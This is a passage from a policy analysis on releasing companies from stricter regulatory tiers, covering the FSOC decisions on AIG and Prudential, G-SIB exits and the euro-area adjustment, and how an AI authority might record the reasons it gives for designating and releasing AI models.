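Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) reports that six members voted to release AIG and three voted against. The majority included Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen, whom President Obama had appointed, so the vote did not split purely along party lines. Jay Clayton, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recused himself because of a conflict of interest.

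AIG's release required the votes of two-thirds of the members "then serving", a phrase whose meaning nobody had settled in advance. That meant seven votes if all ten members counted, or six if the recused member was excluded. Mnuchin ruled that a recused member was not "then serving", so six votes were enough, and a simple majority upheld the ruling. Melvin Watt, the head of the housing finance regulator, objected that this turned a two-thirds rule into a majority decision.

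Watt also objected that the Council had never tested AIG under the activities standard. An opinion article in The Hill criticised the Council for giving less than 24 hours' notice of the meeting, although its own policy called for seven days. In letters to the Council, Senators Warren and Whitehouse (2017) argued that the decision had no substantive justification because the risks identified in 2013 still existed.

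Some support for the release came from opposition to designation itself. Keith Noreika, the acting head of the national bank regulator, wrote that choosing individual companies for stricter rules creates winners and losers, and welcomed the Council "getting out of that line of business". A member with that view would presumably vote to release almost any company.

### Prudential

Prudential was the largest life insurer in the United States. The Council designated it in September 2013 by seven votes to two and released it in October 2018. By then its assets had grown by 17%, to $832 billion. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2018) conceded that parts of the business had not changed materially, but gave several reasons for the release:

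- Prudential had more equity, less long-term debt and more highly liquid assets. Its assets, leaving out accounts where customers bear the investment risk, fell from 11.6 to 9.7 times its equity.
- Large banks had less at stake in the company.
- New Jersey had gained the power to supervise the whole group.
- A new analysis found no significant risk that customer withdrawals would force sales large enough to disrupt markets.

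Kress calls the decision unwise and illegal, arguing that the Council was in effect admitting a mistake it had made in 2013, although its procedures told it to look for changes since then. Kress also criticizes the Council's evidence on withdrawals, which came from AIG's experience in 2008, when a government rescue had reassured customers, from several small insurers that failed in the early 1990s, and from a rating agency's model whose basis the Council could not fully explain. Kress further argues that New Jersey's ability to monitor a group does not give it clear authority to set capital rules for that group.

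Parts of this criticism go too far. The Council did identify real improvements in Prudential's finances, and its promise to "focus on" material changes did not rule out considering other factors. But it was inconsistent in its use of SRISK, an academic measure of how short of capital a firm would be in a market crash. The Council cited AIG's near-zero SRISK in AIG's favour. A year later, when Prudential had the third-highest SRISK of any US financial company, the Council decided that the measure did not suit insurers.

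The vote was unanimous. Clayton recused himself again, but this time another SEC commissioner voted in his place, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The last SIFI falls* (2018). Watt voted for the release but complained again, in *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2018), that the Council had not tested the activities standard. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform (2018) argued that regulators were wrong to remove the company.

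Nobody sued the Council over the release, as Kress had predicted. Prudential estimated that its designation cost $135 million a year, so a designated company has good reason to challenge its designation in court. A rival could sue over a release but would gain little from winning, and ordinary citizens would probably have no right to bring the case. Courts therefore check whether a regulator was too strict far more often than whether it was too lenient.

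| Company | Change in the company | Change in the test | Who decided | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital, 2016 | Assets down by more than half, commercial paper down 88% | None of importance | Council, unanimously, with one recusal | Unclear whether a smaller change would have been enough |
| MetLife, 2016 | Nearly 20% smaller, but this played no part | Court held the Council to its guidance and required it to consider cost | One judge; the government later dropped its appeal | The Council said the likelihood test was too demanding |
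| AIG, 2017 | Assets down 9%, debt down 58% | Lower estimate of withdrawals | Council, 6–3, with one recusal | Core risk unchanged; seven votes needed |
| Prudential, 2018 | Assets up 17%, but less debt and more equity | Lower estimate of withdrawals, more weight on state supervision | Council, unanimously | The Council was reversing its own judgement without a real change in the company |

### Guidance that changes with the administration

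Prudential's release left the tier empty. The Council then rewrote the rules for entering it. Under its 2019 guidance, it would try to deal with risky activities across a whole industry before designating any single company. It would also weigh the costs and benefits of designation and assess how likely the company was to get into distress. Both of these additions addressed objections that Collyer had raised.

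Under President Biden, the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), in force since January 2024, dropped all three requirements. Because the Council announced the change openly, it would have a good answer to Collyer's complaint that it had ignored its own guidance on vulnerability. Her objection on cost would still apply, since it did not depend on the guidance.

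In March 2026, during President Trump's second term, the Council proposed another reversal. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes the proposal as largely a return to the 2019 version, with its activities-based approach and cost-benefit analysis. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) says it would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The Council voted unanimously to publish the proposal, according to the U.S. Treasury Department.

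Comments closed on 14 May, and the Council discussed nonbank designations again on 15 July, as Newsroom America reports. It is unclear whether the Council has adopted a final version. Later that month, an audit by the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) still examined the 2023 process.

The standard for entry has moved with each change of party in the White House since 2017. But the Council has designated no company since MetLife in 2014, so neither the 2019 nor the 2023 standard has been tested in practice. A company near the threshold can reasonably expect to gain more by waiting for the next election than by shrinking. Kress thinks Prudential made that calculation.

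### How banks leave the G-SIB list

Banks leave the G-SIB list when their score falls below the cutoff, unless supervisors use their limited power to override it. The Financial Stability Board has removed banks in very different circumstances:

- **Shrinkage.** Lloyds and Commerzbank left in 2012 because their global importance had declined. Royal Bank of Scotland left in 2018, after cutting its assets from about £2.4 trillion in 2008 to about £740 billion.
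- **Failure or merger.** Dexia left in 2012 while governments were winding it up. Credit Suisse left in 2023 because UBS had taken it over in a rescue. UBS moved up a bucket in the same list, so part of the importance had only changed address.
- **Growth of others.** If a bank scores 133 and stays the same while every sample total grows by 5%, its score falls to 127 and it leaves.

It is hard to find a bank that left the list purely because others grew, since each bank's own business changes too. But the effect is visible in the list as a whole, where the number of Chinese banks rose from one to five between 2011 and 2023 while the number of European banks fell from 17 to 11. Some European banks shrank or failed, but the growth of Chinese banks also lowered the shares of those that did neither.

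The French group BPCE left the G-SIB list in 2017 and returned in 2018, which an exit margin might have prevented. Banks' exits from the list have still caused much less controversy than AIG's or Prudential's removals. Disputes about the list tend to be about the formula. Anyone can recalculate a bank's score from the published data, and supervisors don't have to argue that a particular bank has become safe.

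### The euro-area adjustment

One such dispute ended in a special rule for European banks. Cross-border business raises a bank's score because a failure involving several countries is harder to manage. Banks in the euro area argued that a French bank's business in Italy should count as domestic, because the countries of the European banking union share a supervisor and an authority for winding up failed banks.

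In May 2022 the Basel Committee agreed to meet them partway. It now calculates a second score for G-SIBs based in the banking union, which gives them 66% of the reduction they would get if all business within the union counted as domestic. Suppose a bank scores 350, and 120 of those points come from cross-border activity, half of it within the union:

full reduction = 120 × 0.5 = 60 points

recognised reduction = 60 × 0.66 ≈ 40 points

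The bank's second score is 310, which moves it from bucket 3 to bucket 2 and lowers its surcharge from 2.0% to 1.5%. If it has €700 billion in risk-weighted assets, it needs €3.5 billion less capital, although it has not sold or closed anything.

BNP Paribas made this move in the November 2022 list, the first after the decision, and the adjustment probably helped. Its surcharge returned to 2% in November 2026, so a redefinition does not permanently protect a bank whose score keeps rising.

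There is a case for some relief, because a shared supervisor makes a cross-border failure easier to handle. But the union still has no common deposit insurance, and governments could put their own depositors first in a crisis. The 66% figure looks more like a compromise than a measurement. The Committee limited its effect by letting the second score move a bank to a lower bucket but not take it off the list.

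### Applying the record to AI

As of early December 2026, no regulator has announced releasing an AI model or developer from a stricter tier, or refusing a request for release, though the European Commission may have handled such requests privately. An AI authority can therefore still settle its procedure before the first public dispute.

AI models mostly can't leave a regulatory tier the way GE Capital did. A provider can't sell off the part of a model that made it dangerous, as GE did with its consumer lending. It can limit the number of users, but that helps only if the authority designated the model because of its reach. A developer has more ways to get itself out of a tier than to get a model out, because it can sell a subsidiary to lower its revenue.

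Most requests to release a model from the tier will therefore resemble AIG's or Prudential's. The model will be much the same as when it entered, and the provider will argue that newer models are more capable, that defences have improved or that the first assessment was too pessimistic. Any of these can be a good reason, but reasons of this kind caused the most trouble at the Council, because outsiders could not tell whether the Council was responding to new evidence or had only changed its attitude.

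An AI authority has one advantage here. The Council could not rerun 2013 to see how many AIG customers would have withdrawn their money, but a tester can keep an exact copy of a model and repeat the original test on it. This works only if the authority records its reasons at entry in a form that someone can check later. For an invented model, the record might look like this:

| Reason for designation | Evidence recorded at entry | What would be enough for release |
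|---|---|---|
| Wide business use | 40,000 registered business users | Fewer than 10,000 for a full year |
| Skill at cyberattacks | Breaks into 14 of 20 test networks | Breaks into no more than 2 when the networks have current defences |
| Close to the frontier | Third-highest score on a named index | A set distance behind the leader for a full year |

With the last column, the provider would know what to aim for, which GE Capital did not. But it might then do just enough to qualify. The authority should therefore be able to refuse a release if it finds a serious danger that is not in the record, provided it publishes the evidence. If a release condition changes, the authority should report results under both the old and the new condition, as it would for a changed test definition. A new administration could still loosen the rules, but everyone would see how much of a release was due to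 the loosening.

Published dissents helped outsiders judge the AIG decision. Many figures were blacked out, so Gruenberg's dissent is one of the clearest public accounts of which assumptions had changed. The European Commission decides as a single body and doesn't normally publish dissents, but it could ask the Scientific Panel for an opinion on each proposed release and publish that opinion, including any minority view. An authority that votes should decide beforehand how to count members who recuse themselves.

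Lawsuits challenging a release may be somewhat more likely in AI than they were for Prudential. There are few leading developers, and one that still has to pay for audits and security could lose business to a rival that no longer does. But it might also welcome the rival's release as a precedent for its own. A legislature that wants courts to check releases as well as designations could give the right to sue to someone with no stake in looser rules, such as a public advocate or a consumer organisation.
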